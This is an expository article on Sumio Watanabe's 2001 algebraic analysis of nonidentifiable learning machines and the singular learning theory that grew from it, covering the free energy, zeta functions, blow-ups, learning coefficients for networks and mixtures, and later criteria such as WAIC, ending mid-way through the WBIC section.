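# Watanabe's "Algebraic Analysis for Nonidentifiable Learning Machines" (2001) and the start of singular learning theory

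## Before 1999: why standard statistics did not cover neural networks

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that studies models in which many different parameter settings produce exactly the same predictions. Neural networks are the best-known example. Sumio Watanabe, then at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, started the theory with a short conference paper in 1999 and a full-length article, *Algebraic Analysis for Nonidentifiable Learning Machines*, in the journal *Neural Computation* in 2001. He proved that when a Bayesian learner uses such a model to predict n data points one after another, its expected total log loss exceeds that of the true distribution by an amount that grows as λ log n, where λ depends on the geometry of the set of parameters that reproduce the true distribution. About two decades later, AI alignment researchers began using λ to study trained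 networks.

Statisticians already had a formula of this form, with d/2 in place of Watanabe's λ, where d is the number of parameters. Its derivation fails for neural networks, and people had encountered this failure for years before anyone knew what should replace d/2.

### The Bayesian setting

Suppose data points X₁, …, Xₙ come independently from an unknown probability distribution q(x), called the truth. A model is a family of distributions p(x|w), one for each parameter w, a list of d real numbers. In a neural network, w holds all the weights, and x is an input together with its output. Before seeing any data, the user picks a prior φ(w), a probability density over parameters. Bayes's rule then gives the posterior, which is the product of φ(w) and p(X₁|w)···p(Xₙ|w), the probability of the data under w, rescaled so that the total is one.

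A Bayesian averages p(x|w) over the whole posterior to get the predictive distribution for the next data point, rather than choosing a single best w. Every parameter that is still plausible therefore contributes to the prediction.

To measure how far a parameter is from the truth, statisticians use the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

K(w) = ∫ q(x) log( q(x) / p(x|w) ) dx

This is how much lower the log probability is under w than under the truth, averaged over data drawn from the truth. It is zero when p(x|w) equals q(x) and positive otherwise. If the model contains the truth, as the rest of this section assumes, the true parameters are exactly the zeros of K. In *Algebraic Analysis for Non-Regular Learning Machines* (1999), Watanabe wrote H(w) for the same function and called a model identifiable when it has only one true parameter.

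The cost of learning is the stochastic complexity, which physicists call the free energy:

F(n) = −E[ log ∫ exp(−n Kₙ(w)) φ(w) dw ]

Here Kₙ(w) is the average of log( q(Xᵢ) / p(Xᵢ|w) ) over the actual sample, and E averages over possible samples. The integral is the probability of the data under the model and prior, divided by their probability under the true distribution q. So F(n) is the expected total log probability that a forecaster loses over n data points by not knowing w in advance.

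F(n) also fixes how well the model predicts. Take the integral for n + 1 data points and divide it by the integral for n. The result is the predictive probability of the new point divided by its true probability. Minus the logarithm of this, averaged, is the divergence from the truth to the predictive distribution, or generalization error G(n), and therefore

G(n) = F(n + 1) − F(n)

F(n) is the running total of prediction errors. If it grows like c log n, the error on the next point should shrink like c/n. *Algebraic Information Geometry for Learning Machines with Singularities* mentions two further uses. Stochastic complexity can guide the choice of prior, and it can also be used to choose between models fitted to the same data. If the models have equal prior probabilities, the one with the smallest stochastic complexity has the highest posterior probability and should be preferred. The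 paper's definition keeps the log probability of the data under the true distribution, but that term is the same for every model and cancels in any comparison.

### The regular case and the BIC

Suppose that exactly one parameter w₀ fits the truth and that K curves upward from it in every direction. The curvature of K at w₀ is the Fisher information matrix I. Its entry in row i and column j is the average product of the derivatives of log p(x|w) with respect to wᵢ and wⱼ, so it records how quickly the distribution changes as the parameters move. Upward curvature in every direction means that I is positive definite, and close to w₀

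K(w) ≈ ½ (w − w₀)ᵀ I (w − w₀)

Put this into the integral and it becomes a Gaussian one. The posterior is a bell of width about 1/√n in each of the d directions, and the integral equals φ(w₀) (2π/n)^(d/2) / √(det I). Sampling noise moves the centre of the bell a little, but this changes F(n) only by a bounded amount. Minus the logarithm gives

F(n) = (d/2) log n + a bounded term

Each parameter adds ½ log n to the leading term, whatever its role in the model. With ten parameters and a thousand data points, that term is 5 × 6.9, or about 35 units of log probability, and the expected error on the next point is about 10/2000, or 0.005.

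Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, calls a truth regular for a model when there is one best parameter and the curvature there is positive definite, and singular otherwise. Singularity therefore depends on both the model and the truth, so the same network can be regular for one truth and singular for another.

Schwarz (1978), in *Estimating the Dimension of a Model*, turned the regular formula into a rule for choosing between models. The rule, now called the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), is to subtract ½ k log n from each model's maximum log likelihood, where k is the model's number of parameters and n is the number of observations, and choose the model with the largest result. The AIC, which Hirotugu Akaike had proposed a few years earlier, subtracts k instead, so the BIC favours small models more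 strongly when there are eight or more observations.

Schwarz proved his result for linear submodels of exponential families, a class of distributions that includes the normal. In these models, the curvature matrix is the covariance matrix of a statistic, so it is positive definite. This let him bound the log likelihood near its peak between two quadratic functions, both of which give the same ½ k log n. He also required a prior density that is locally bounded and stays away from zero. A model with only two parameters can violate both requirements.

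### A model with two crossing lines

Consider the model

y = abx + noise

where the noise is Gaussian with variance one and the parameters are a and b. It is the smallest possible linear neural network: b is the weight into a single hidden unit and a is the weight out of it. Let the truth be zero output, so that y is pure noise, and let the inputs satisfy E[x²] = 2. For a fixed x the divergence between two unit Gaussians whose means differ by abx is (abx)²/2. Averaging over x gives

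K(a, b) = a²b²

The true parameters are the points where ab = 0. They make up the a-axis and the b-axis, which cross at the origin.

The Fisher information matrix at (a, b) has rows (2b², 2ab) and (2ab, 2a²). Its determinant is zero everywhere, so the Gaussian recipe fails because it divides by the square root of that determinant. Away from the crossing, near (a₀, 0), K is roughly a₀²b², a trough that is flat along the line and curved across it. It seems reasonable there to ignore the flat direction and count only the curved one toward the penalty for learning. But the trough widens as a₀ shrinks, and at the origin K has no second-order part. The best quadratic approximation there is the zero function, which would make the penalty zero.

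With n = 10,000, a parameter is barely distinguishable from the truth when nK(w) is below about 1, which here means |ab| below 0.01. In a regular model with curvature of order one, such parameters would fill a small ellipse reaching about 0.01 in each direction. In this model, they include both (1, 0.01) and (0.1, 0.1), and they fill a four-pointed star with long arms along the axes, which no ellipse resembles.

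Since only the product c = ab matters, the model can be rewritten as y = cx, which is regular and has one parameter, but the prior must then be rewritten in terms of c too. If a and b are uniform between −1 and 1, then c has density ½ log(1/|c|), which is infinite at the true value, c = 0, and so violates Schwarz's condition that the prior be bounded. The change of parameters has moved the singularity from K into the prior. Amari, Park and Ozeki (2006), in *Singularities Affect Dynamics of Learning in Neuromanifolds*, show this more generally. A smooth prior over the weights, seen as a prior over the functions that a network can compute, is infinitely denser at the singular points than elsewhere, and therefore favours networks with fewer working hidden units.

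### Networks and mixtures with parts to spare

Ordinary networks are nonlinear, so let the hidden unit apply tanh: y = a tanh(bx) + noise. If the truth is zero output, the true parameters are again the two lines ab = 0. Now let the truth be 2 tanh(3x). Only (2, 3) and (−2, −3) fit, and the information matrix is positive definite at both. The model still counts as nonidentifiable, but having two separate peaks instead of one lowers F(n) by only log 2, and the (d/2) log n term remains. The classical theory fails when the network has a hidden unit that the truth does not need, as in the zero-output case.

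Larger networks can be redundant in more ways. A unit with zero output weight can have any input weights, and a unit with zero input weights can have any output weight. If two units have the same input weights, only the sum of their output weights matters. Fukumizu's *Likelihood Ratio of Unidentifiable Models and Multilayer Neural Networks* considers a network with two hidden units, each with a bias, when the true function is b₀ tanh(a₀x). In one set of solutions, the first unit computes this function, and the second has zero output weight and any input weight and bias. In another, both units have input weight a₀ and zero bias, and their output weights sum to b₀. The two sets meet where the second unit has input weight a₀, zero bias and zero output weight, so this network has a crossing too.

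Mixture models, which describe data as coming from several overlapping groups, behave in the same way. If the true distribution is a single normal with mean μ₀, a mixture of two normal components with means μ₁ and μ₂ and weights v and 1 − v can match it in three ways. Both means can equal μ₀, with v arbitrary; v can be 0, with μ₂ equal to μ₀ and μ₁ arbitrary; or v can be 1, with μ₁ equal to μ₀ and μ₂ arbitrary. In the three-dimensional parameter space, these true parameters form three lines joined at two corners. *Singular learning theory*, Watanabe's introductory web page, gives Boltzmann machines, reduced rank regression and latent Dirichlet allocation (a model of topics in text) as further examples.

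This situation is common in practice. People who fit a network don't know how many hidden units are needed to represent the true distribution, and they usually include plenty. Watanabe observes that applications often use learning machines that are rather complex for the number of training samples, and that a quadratic approximation of the loss fails even when a network is only almost redundant.

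### What statisticians had found by 1999

Amari and colleagues trace the first remarks on the odd behaviour of mixtures to Harold Hotelling and Hermann Weyl in 1939. Later researchers built on John Hartigan's 1985 result about the likelihood ratio, which compares the best fit of a larger model with that of a smaller one. In regular problems, when the smaller model is true, twice the log of this ratio approaches a chi-squared distribution as data accumulate, and statisticians rely on that to judge whether an improvement in fit is real. Hartigan compared a mixture of two normal components with a single one, and found that when the data came from a single component and the means were unrestricted, the ratio tended to infinity.

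As Fukumizu explains the argument, the second component can have a tiny weight and sit anywhere, and each location gives another chance to fit the noise. Locations far enough apart give nearly independent chances, and the largest of m independent standard normal draws is about √(2 log m), which grows without bound. Hartigan conjectured that the log likelihood ratio grows like log log n, and others later proved it. This growth is extremely slow (log log of a million is about 2.6), but the chi-squared tables are still wrong. Fukumizu later proved that the growth is at least of order log n for networks with at least two spare hidden units.

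The first warnings about neural networks came from practice. People had long reported that Akaike's criterion (AIC) did a poor job of choosing the size of a multilayer perceptron, the standard layered network of the period. According to Amari and colleagues, Katsuyuki Hagiwara, Naohiro Toda and Shiro Usui were the first to see why, in 1993. The derivation of the AIC assumes that the best-fitting parameter has a Gaussian distribution around the true one, with a covariance equal to the inverse Fisher information matrix divided by the sample size n, but that inverse does not exist when a network has more units than it needs.

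Kenji Fukumizu then worked out exactly when the information matrix is singular for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units and inputs that can take any value. He proved the theorem in full in a 1996 article and sketched the proof in a conference paper. The matrix is singular if and only if some hidden unit has all its input weights zero, some hidden unit has all its output weights zero, or two hidden units have the same input weights and bias up to a common change of sign. It is easy to check that any one of these conditions makes the matrix singular. For the converse, he showed that without them the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its parameters are linearly independent functions. He did this by extending the derivatives to the complex plane and examining where the sigmoid becomes infinite.

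Fukumizu's use of the theorem in *Active Learning in Multilayer Perceptrons* shows how people dealt with singularities at the time. His method for choosing training inputs needed the inverse of the matrix, so he deleted redundant hidden units during training to keep the matrix invertible. In a test with three hidden units and a true function that needed only one, his method clearly beat passive sampling. This is a sensible engineering solution, but it avoids the singular case and leaves open how a network behaves if its redundant units remain. As late as 1999, Fukumizu wrote in *Generalization Error of Linear Neural Networks in Unidentifiable Cases* that little was known about maximum likelihood estimation in such cases.

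Even less was known about the Bayesian side. Hartigan, Hagiwara and Fukumizu had studied the single best-fitting parameter, or the matrix that should describe its scatter. Neither the parameter nor the matrix gives F(n), which averages over all parameters. In his summary of his 2000 to 2002 research grant, in the Japanese grants database KAKEN, Watanabe wrote that no existing learning theory applied to singular models.

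Counting parameters or finding the rank of the information matrix does not settle which coefficient should replace d/2, even for y = abx. The model has two parameters, which would give a coefficient of 1. The information matrix has rank one on either line away from the crossing, which would give ½, and rank zero at the crossing, which would give 0. The integral in F(n) runs over all of these points together.

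## 1999 to 2001: the theorem and its proof

For the crossing lines of y = abx, the number that replaces d/2 is ½, and F(n) also has a smaller, negative term in log log n. Both results follow from a general theorem that Watanabe published several times in quick succession. He presented it at a conference in Tokyo in December 1999, in *Algebraic Analysis for Singular Statistical Estimation* (Watanabe, 1999). *Algebraic Analysis for Non-Regular Learning Machines*, his paper from the same year for the machine learning conference NIPS, contains the theorem, an outline of the proof and an example in seven pages. *Algebraic Analysis for Nonidentifiable Learning Machines* (Watanabe, 2001) covers the subject in 35 pages.

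### The statement

In the NIPS paper, Watanabe requires that at least one parameter reproduce the true distribution exactly, and he makes three further assumptions. The prior must be infinitely differentiable and vanish outside a bounded region. The log loss, log( q(x) / p(x|w) ), must be analytic in w, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every w. The distance within which the series converges must not shrink to zero as x varies, a condition that holds if the data lie in a bounded range.

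Under these assumptions there are a positive rational number λ and a whole number m such that

F(n) = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1)

where O(1) stands for a remainder that stays below some constant however large n becomes. The two numbers satisfy 0 < λ ≤ d/2 and 1 ≤ m ≤ d.

Both come from the zeta function of the model:

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw

Here z is a complex number. The integral converges when the real part of z is positive, but ζ extends to the rest of the complex plane except for poles on the negative real axis, where it becomes infinite. The largest pole, the one closest to zero, is at z = −λ, and m is its order, so ζ(z) behaves there like a multiple of 1/(z + λ)^m. For example, take one parameter with K = w² and a uniform prior between −1 and 1. The integral equals 1/(2z + 1), which is defined everywhere except at z = −½, so m = 1 and λ = ½, the regular value for d = 1.

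*An Approach with Toric Varieties for Singular Learning Machines* (Castillo-Villalba and González-Cervantes, 2017) restates the theorems of the journal article. These differ from the NIPS version mainly in their conditions. In a remark in the NIPS paper, Watanabe notes that the upper bound on F(n) holds without the assumptions on the prior and on convergence. In the journal article this is a separate theorem, valid for any prior density, with λ and m computed from a smooth function that lies below the prior. A second theorem gives the two-sided bound for regression with Gaussian noise, the usual setting for a neural network.

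### The upper bound

The integral in F(n) contains Kₙ(w), the average loss on the actual sample, which is random. The first step is to remove the randomness. The logarithm of an integral of exponentials is a convex function of the exponents, so Jensen's inequality gives

F(n) ≤ F₀(n) = −log ∫ exp(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw

The right-hand side depends on n but not on any data.

The next step is to sort the parameters by their loss. Let v(t) be the probability density of the loss under the prior, so that v(t) dt is the prior probability that K(w) lies between t and t + dt. This turns integrals over d dimensions into integrals over one:

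ζ(z) = ∫ t^z v(t) dt

F₀(n) = −log ∫ exp(−nt) v(t) dt

The first is called the Mellin transform of v and the second contains its Laplace transform. When n is large, exp(−nt) is negligible unless t is about 1/n or less, so only the behaviour of v near zero matters. The poles of ζ describe this behaviour. If v(t) = t^(λ−1) for t below some small ε, that range contributes ε^(z+λ)/(z + λ) to ζ(z), giving ζ a pole at −λ. An extra factor (−log t)^(m−1) in v raises the order of the pole to m.

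The proof needs the reverse direction, from poles to v. An inverse Mellin transform supplies it, provided that ζ is defined to the left of its first pole, where the original integral diverges. For this, Watanabe used a theorem from algebraic analysis that he credits to Sato, Bernstein, Björk and Kashiwara. For any analytic K there are a differential operator D and a polynomial b(z), the b-function, with

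D K^(z+1) = b(z) K^z

If K = w², for instance, D can be the second derivative, because differentiating w^(2z+2) twice gives (2z + 2)(2z + 1) w^(2z). Substitute the identity into ζ(z), divide by b(z), and integrate by parts so that the derivatives act on the prior instead of on K:

ζ(z) = (1/b(z)) ∫ K(w)^(z+1) D*φ(w) dw

D* is the operator that integration by parts produces. The exponent of K has gone up by one, so the new integral converges one unit further to the left, and any new poles can only be at the roots of b. Repeating the step extends the original integral to the whole complex plane. The prior has to be smooth so that its derivatives exist, and it has to vanish outside a bounded region so that there are no boundary terms. Because the roots of b are negative rational numbers, λ is rational.

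However, the roots of b are only candidates for poles. *Algebraic analysis for neural network learning* (Watanabe, 1999) describes λ and m in terms of a zero of this polynomial and its multiplicity, but that zero need not be the largest. In the regular case K = a² + b² + c², the Laplace operator gives the polynomial (2z + 2)(2z + 3), with roots −1 and −3/2, but ζ has no pole at −1. Its largest pole is at −3/2, so λ = 3/2 = d/2, as expected for a regular model.

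To get from the pole to log n, put v(t) ≈ c t^(λ−1) (−log t)^(m−1) into the Laplace transform and substitute s = nt. The integral becomes a constant times n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1), and minus its logarithm is

F₀(n) = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1)

Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, notes that the volume of parameters with K(w) < t shrinks in proportion to t^λ (−log t)^(m−1) as t goes to zero. Geometrically, F(n) is therefore, up to a constant, minus the log of the prior probability that K(w) < 1/n. In a regular model, these parameters fill an ellipsoid whose volume shrinks in proportion to t^(d/2), which is faster than in a singular model.

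### The lower bound

Jensen's inequality works in one direction only. For the other, Watanabe had to show that luck in the sample cannot make F(n) much smaller than F₀(n). The danger is near the true parameters, where K(w) is tiny and the random error in Kₙ(w) might swamp it. He therefore compared the error with the square root of the loss, and defined

A = sup √n |Kₙ(w) − K(w)| / √K(w)

where the supremum, or least upper bound, runs over all parameters w. He proved that the average of A² stays below a constant for every n.

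The model y = abx + noise shows why this is plausible. In this model, Kₙ − K equals −ab times the sample average of xy, plus (ab)² times another average whose expected value is zero. Since √K = |ab|, dividing by √K cancels one factor of ab in each term. The remaining terms are ordinary sampling errors, which stay bounded in mean square when multiplied by √n.

The general argument works in the same way. Near a true parameter, Watanabe wrote the log loss as a finite sum of terms gⱼ(w) fⱼ(x, w), where each gⱼ vanishes at the true parameter and the fⱼ are linearly independent functions of x. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, n(Kₙ − K)² is at most the sum of the gⱼ² times a random factor with bounded mean. K is at least a constant times the same sum, so the sum cancels when n(Kₙ − K)² is divided by K. At a true parameter the ratio in A is 0/0, and in the example its limit changes sign with ab,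 but a bound on its size is enough for this theorem.

The rest is short. For any w,

nKₙ(w) ≥ nK(w) − A √(nK(w)) ≥ ½ nK(w) − ½ A²

which gives F(n) ≥ F₀(n/2) minus a constant. Halving n lowers λ log n by only λ log 2, so the upper and lower bounds agree up to a constant.

### Resolution of singularities

To compute λ for an actual model, Watanabe used a change of coordinates. Suppose that in coordinates u₁, …, u_d the loss K is a product of powers uⱼ^(2kⱼ), and that the prior times the Jacobian of the coordinate change is a product of powers |uⱼ|^(hⱼ), both up to positive factors. The Jacobian measures how much the change stretches volume. The zeta function then splits into one-dimensional integrals of u^(2kz+h), each of which has a factor 1/(2kz + h + 1) and so a pole at z = −(h + 1)/(2k). The largest pole belongs to the smallest ratio:

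λ = min (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ)

The minimum runs over all coordinates with kⱼ > 0 in all the patches needed to cover the true parameters. The multiplicity m is the largest number of coordinates in a single patch that attain this minimum, so it cannot exceed d.

Heisuke Hironaka had proved in 1964 that such coordinates always exist and that a finite number of steps called blow-ups will produce them. The regular loss K = a² + b² is a sum rather than a product, and it needs one blow-up. Setting a = u and b = uv turns it into u²(1 + v²), with Jacobian |u|. This replaces the origin with the line u = 0, on which v gives the direction of approach. For u, 2k = 2 and h = 1, so the ratio is 1, which is d/2 for two parameters. A second patch with a and b exchanged gives the same value.

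A change of coordinates leaves the integral ζ(z) unchanged, so every resolution gives the same λ and m. Each true parameter also has its own local learning coefficient. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) states that the global λ is the minimum of these local values. The points with the smallest value have the most prior probability close to them and dominate the integral when n is large.

The bound λ ≤ d/2 holds because K has a minimum at each true parameter w₀, so near w₀ it is at most a constant multiple of |w − w₀|². This quadratic has λ = d/2, and a smaller K can only increase the volume of parameters with near-zero loss, which cannot raise λ. But the prior has to be positive at w₀. Watanabe showed in *Algebraic Information Geometry for Learning Machines with Singularities* that λ is at least d/2 under Jeffreys' prior, which is proportional to the square root of det I and therefore vanishes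 at singularities.

### The crossing lines solved

The loss K = a²b² is already a product of powers, so it needs no blow-up. Both coordinates have 2k = 2 and h = 0, which makes both ratios ½. Therefore λ = ½ and m = 2.

The zeta function confirms this. With a and b uniform between −1 and 1, it is the square of the one-parameter integral, ζ(z) = 1/(2z + 1)², which has a double pole at −½. Differentiating (ab)^(2z+2) twice in a and twice in b gives (2z + 2)²(2z + 1)² (ab)^(2z), so the b-function b(z) has double roots at −½ and −1. The uniform prior breaks the smoothness assumption because it drops abruptly to zero at the edge of the square. But a smooth prior that is positive at the origin has the same largest pole, since it lies between two positive constants near the origin.

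So

F(n) = ½ log n − log log n + O(1)

At n = 1,000,000, the growing terms total 6.9 − 2.6, or about 4.3, compared with 13.8 from (d/2) log n. The smaller total corresponds to a larger volume of parameters where K is small. Under the uniform prior, the probability that K is below one millionth, which means |ab| < 0.001, is about 1 in 126, compared with about 1 in 1.3 million for the regular loss a² + b².

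Of the three answers that parameter counting suggested (1, ½ and 0), ½ is correct, and it is also the value given by points on the lines away from the crossing. The crossing adds the second pole factor, and with it the log log n term. The smaller model y = cx, with a bounded, positive prior on c, has F(n) = ½ log n + O(1), so F(n) for the redundant version is lower by log log n when the true output is zero. If the truth were y = 0.5x, the true parameters would form smooth curves with no crossing, m would be 1, and this advantage would disappear.

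### Two tanh units

Watanabe's own example in the NIPS paper is a network with two hidden units,

y = a tanh(bx) + c tanh(dx) + noise

whose true output is zero. It has four parameters (d is now one of the weights), so the regular coefficient would be 2. Expanding tanh in powers of x gives ab + cd as the coefficient of x, and ab³ + cd³ times a constant as the coefficient of x³. The higher coefficients add no new conditions. For example,

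ab⁵ + cd⁵ = (b² + d²)(ab³ + cd³) − b²d²(ab + cd)

so it vanishes whenever the first two do. Near the origin, K is therefore comparable to

(ab + cd)² + (ab³ + cd³)²

Several blow-ups lead to new coordinates s, t, u and v, with

a = s, b = t³v − tuv, c = suv, d = t

In these coordinates, ab + cd becomes st³v, and ab³ + cd³ becomes st³v times another polynomial. The loss is s²t⁶v² times a factor that is never below 1, and the Jacobian is |st³v|. The ratio is (1 + 1)/2 = 1 for s and v, and (3 + 1)/6 = 2/3 for t. The coordinate u does not appear as a factor. Watanabe concludes that λ = 2/3 and m = 1, and that no other point of the true set gives a smaller value than the origin.

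The value 2/3 is easier to understand at a point where b = d = 0 and a and c are non-zero with different absolute values. There, p = ab + cd can replace b as a coordinate, and K is comparable to p² + d⁶. The loss is quadratic in p, which contributes ½. It rises only as the sixth power of d, which contributes 1/6. The other two directions are flat and contribute nothing. At n = 1,000,000, the leading term of F(n) is 9.2, a third of the 27.6 for a regular model.

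Complete resolutions are hard to find for larger networks, but a partial one is still useful. Since −λ is the largest pole, any pole −μ that one manages to find gives an upper bound, λ ≤ μ, a method that *Stochastic complexity of Bayesian networks* (2012) applies to another class of models. Watanabe had used it for networks with one hidden layer, M inputs, N outputs, and a bias on each hidden unit. Suppose that the true output is zero and there are H hidden units. Taking a common factor α out of all the output weights takes α² out of K and leaves a Jacobian of α^(HN−1), so there is a pole at −HN/2. Doing the same with the input weights and biases gives a pole at −H(M + 1)/2. If the truth needs r of the H units, the bound becomes

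λ ≤ ½ [ r(M + N + 1) + (H − r) min(M + 1, N) ]

A network with ten inputs, one output and 20 hidden units has 240 parameters, so λ would be 120 if the model were regular. If the true function can be represented with five of those units, the upper bound on λ is 37.5. Each spare unit adds at most ½ to λ, although it has 12 parameters.

### From total cost to prediction error

The error on the next data point is G(n) = F(n + 1) − F(n). Write c(n) for the bounded remainder in the theorem. Subtracting gives, up to much smaller terms,

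G(n) ≈ λ/n − (m − 1)/(n log n) + c(n + 1) − c(n)

The theorem does not justify dropping the last difference, because it limits the size of c(n) but not how much c(n) changes from one n to the next. For example, if c(n) were (λ/2) sin(log n), it would never exceed λ/2, but n·G(n) would swing between about λ/2 and 3λ/2 forever. The total error over the first n points would still grow as λ log n. The theorem does imply that if n·G(n) converges, its limit is λ.

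The NIPS paper states only that if G(n) has an asymptotic expansion, its first terms must be λ/n − (m − 1)/(n log n). In Castillo-Villalba and González-Cervantes, the condition is that c(n + 1) − c(n) is negligible compared with 1/(n log n). The abstract of Watanabe's *Mathematical Foundation for Redundant Statistical Estimation* (2000), a paper for a November 1999 symposium in Yokohama, gives the same formula with no such condition. But his grant report, *2000 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report* (2000), which lists the journal article as in press, still named a rigorous derivation of the prediction error among the following year's tasks.

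The condition matters for the NIPS paper's conclusion that hierarchical models are "better learning machines than regular ones" under Bayesian estimation. For total log loss, the theorem supports this conclusion when the two models have the same number of parameters, both contain the true distribution, and the hierarchical model's λ is below d/2. For the error on the next point, the comparison holds only if the expansion exists. In that case, the two-tanh network has an error of about 2/(3n), against 2/n for a regular model with four parameters. Watanabe (2006), in *Singularities in Learning Theory*, states the limit n·G(n) → λ as a theorem, under an added condition on how large the log loss can become.

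## 2001 to 2025: from a theorem to a number that can be measured

To use the 2001 theorem, one has to know λ, but λ depends on the true distribution, which a learner does not know. Over the next two decades, Watanabe and others generalized the theorem and found ways to estimate λ from data. Watanabe set out the theory in two books, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* (2009) and *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics* (2018).

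### The error on the next data point

The 2001 proof bounds the ratio of the sampling error to √K(w), but at a true parameter this ratio is 0/0. Watanabe later defined it there, using the same change of coordinates that yields λ. In those coordinates K is a product of even powers, so it has a signed square root, and the log loss of every data point is divisible by that root. In the model y = abx + noise, the division is by ab instead of |ab|, so the quotient no longer jumps when ab changes sign. As n grows, the rescaled sampling error approaches a Gaussian process, which describes the shape of the posterior even at singularities.

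With this he no longer had to assume that the prediction error has an expansion. If the model contains the truth, then

G(n) = λ/n + o(1/n)

T(n) = (λ − 2ν)/n + o(1/n)

where o(1/n) stands for a remainder that shrinks faster than 1/n. T(n) is the expected error of the Bayesian prediction on the training data themselves. The new number ν is the singular fluctuation. It is the limit of n/2 times the average posterior variance of log p(Xᵢ|w), so it measures how much the plausible parameters disagree about individual data points.

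In a regular model, λ and ν both equal d/2, so the training error is as far below zero as the prediction error is above it. The gap between them is d/n, which the AIC corrects for. In a singular model, λ and ν can differ, but the gap is still 2ν/n, and ν can be estimated from posterior samples.

Watanabe's widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) takes the average log loss of the Bayesian prediction on the training data and adds the posterior variance of log p(Xᵢ|w), averaged over the n data points. It estimates the prediction loss in both regular and singular models, and its difference from leave-one-out cross-validation shrinks faster than 1/n.

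### When the model does not contain the truth

Real data rarely come from a distribution that the model can reproduce exactly. Let L(w) be the expected log loss, −E[log p(X|w)], which is K(w) plus a constant. Let Lₙ(w) be its average over the sample and w₀ a parameter with the smallest L. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, states the theorem in the form

Fₙ = nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + Rₙ

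Here Fₙ is minus the log probability of the actual sample, with no averaging and nothing subtracted. The remainder Rₙ converges in distribution, and λ and m now come from K(w) − K(w₀).

The theorem needs a condition called relatively finite variance. If f is log( p(x|w₀) / p(x|w) ), the mean of f must be at least some positive constant times the mean of f². This implies that all the best parameters give the same distribution. The condition fails, for example, if a coin is fair but the model allows only probabilities of heads of at most 0.4 or at least 0.6. The values 0.4 and 0.6 are equally good on average, but after 10,000 tosses their log likelihoods typically differ by about 40, while log n is 9.2. Random fluctuations of order √n are then much larger than the λ log n term.

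The condition holds if the model contains the true distribution or is regular for it. Otherwise it can fail, and *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) says it is unclear how reasonable the condition is for experiments on real data.

### Jeffreys' prior removes the advantage

Jeffreys' prior, which is proportional to √(det I), is attractive because it does not depend on the choice of coordinates. But it vanishes at singularities, which raises λ to at least d/2. Watanabe proved that for networks with one hidden layer, λ is exactly d/2 under this prior.

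A single tanh unit, y = a tanh(bx) + noise with zero true output, shows the effect. Near the origin K is comparable to a²b², so a positive prior gives λ = ½. The derivatives of the output with respect to a and b are tanh(bx) and ax/cosh²(bx). As b shrinks they become nearly proportional to each other, and √(det I) falls off like |a||b|³. Using √(det I) as the prior density therefore raises the ratio (h + 1)/(2k) from ½ to 1 for a and from ½ to 2 for b. The smaller ratio gives λ = 1, which is d/2 for two parameters.

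The leading term of the prediction error doubles, from 1/(2n) to 1/n. Since F(n) now has the same form as the BIC, Watanabe concluded that Jeffreys' prior is useful for choosing between models but not for prediction.

### Models with a known λ

Mathematicians have to work out λ separately for each kind of model. In 2005, Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe found it for reduced-rank regression, y = ABx + noise, where A and B are matrices. This is the matrix version of y = abx. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) reports that if both matrices are h by h and the true output is zero, λ is 3h²/8 for even h and (3h² + 1)/8 for odd h. For h = 1 this gives ½, the value for the crossing lines. For h = 100 it gives 3,750, while a regular model with the same number of parameters, 20,000, would have a λ of 10,000.

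Aoyagi published the formula for λ in deep linear networks, which multiply any number of matrices, in 2024. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) restate it in full in *From Global to Local*. For ℓ layers of width h and zero true output, it reduces to λ = h²(ℓ + 1)/(4ℓ) when h is a multiple of ℓ, so adding layers lowers λ. With h = 100, going from one layer to ten raises the number of parameters from 10,000 to 100,000 but lowers λ from 5,000 to 2,750.

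Watanabe lists further work on normal, Poisson and multinomial mixtures, Boltzmann machines and hidden Markov models. Some of this work gives exact values, and some gives only upper bounds.

For networks with one nonlinear hidden layer, Aoyagi found λ for tanh units with a single input in 2009. Kurumadani's upper bound applies to any number of inputs and a broad class of smooth activation functions. To calculate it when the truth needs r of H hidden units, with M inputs, N outputs and no biases, one lists the monomials in the inputs whose degree s appears as a power xˢ in the Taylor series of the activation function. Each monomial is listed N times, and the lowest degrees come first. One then counts down the list until the degrees add up to M(H − r), the number of input weights of the spare units, or the count reaches N(H − r), the number of their output weights. The last monomial can be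 counted as a fraction so that the total does not exceed either limit. Then λ is at most half the count, plus r(M + N)/2.

For Watanabe's tanh network with zero true output, Kurumadani's bound is half the number of terms of 1 + 3 + 5 + … needed to reach the number of hidden units, with part of a term counted as a fraction. Two units take the first term and a third of the second, so the bound is half of 1⅓, or 2/3, the value Watanabe had found by blow-ups. With 100 units, the sum takes exactly ten terms, since 1 + 3 + … + 19 = 100, and the bound is 5. That network has 200 weights, and Watanabe's older bound was 50. With one input, Kurumadani's bounds agree with the known exact values, but with more inputs they can be too high. For the h-by-h reduced-rank model, the rule gives h²/2 instead of 3h²/8.

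Not every singularity lowers λ. *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities* (Graziani, 2026) studies networks with polynomial activation functions, in cases where the true function leaves no unit redundant. Let D be the number of parameters minus the dimension of the group of symmetries, such as rescalings, that leave the network's function unchanged. If the derivative of the function with respect to the weights has rank D at every real parameter that produces the true function, then λ = D/2 and m = 1. If the rank drops to r at one of these parameters, λ is at most (D + r)/4, which is smaller. The set of functions the network can represent may therefore cross itself at the true function without lowering λ, as long as the rank stays at D.

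### Recovering the free energy without λ

Watanabe's widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC) estimates Fₙ without using λ or the true distribution. Raise the likelihood to a power β between 0 and 1, which physicists call the inverse temperature, and define

Fₙ(β) = −log ∫ exp(−nβLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw

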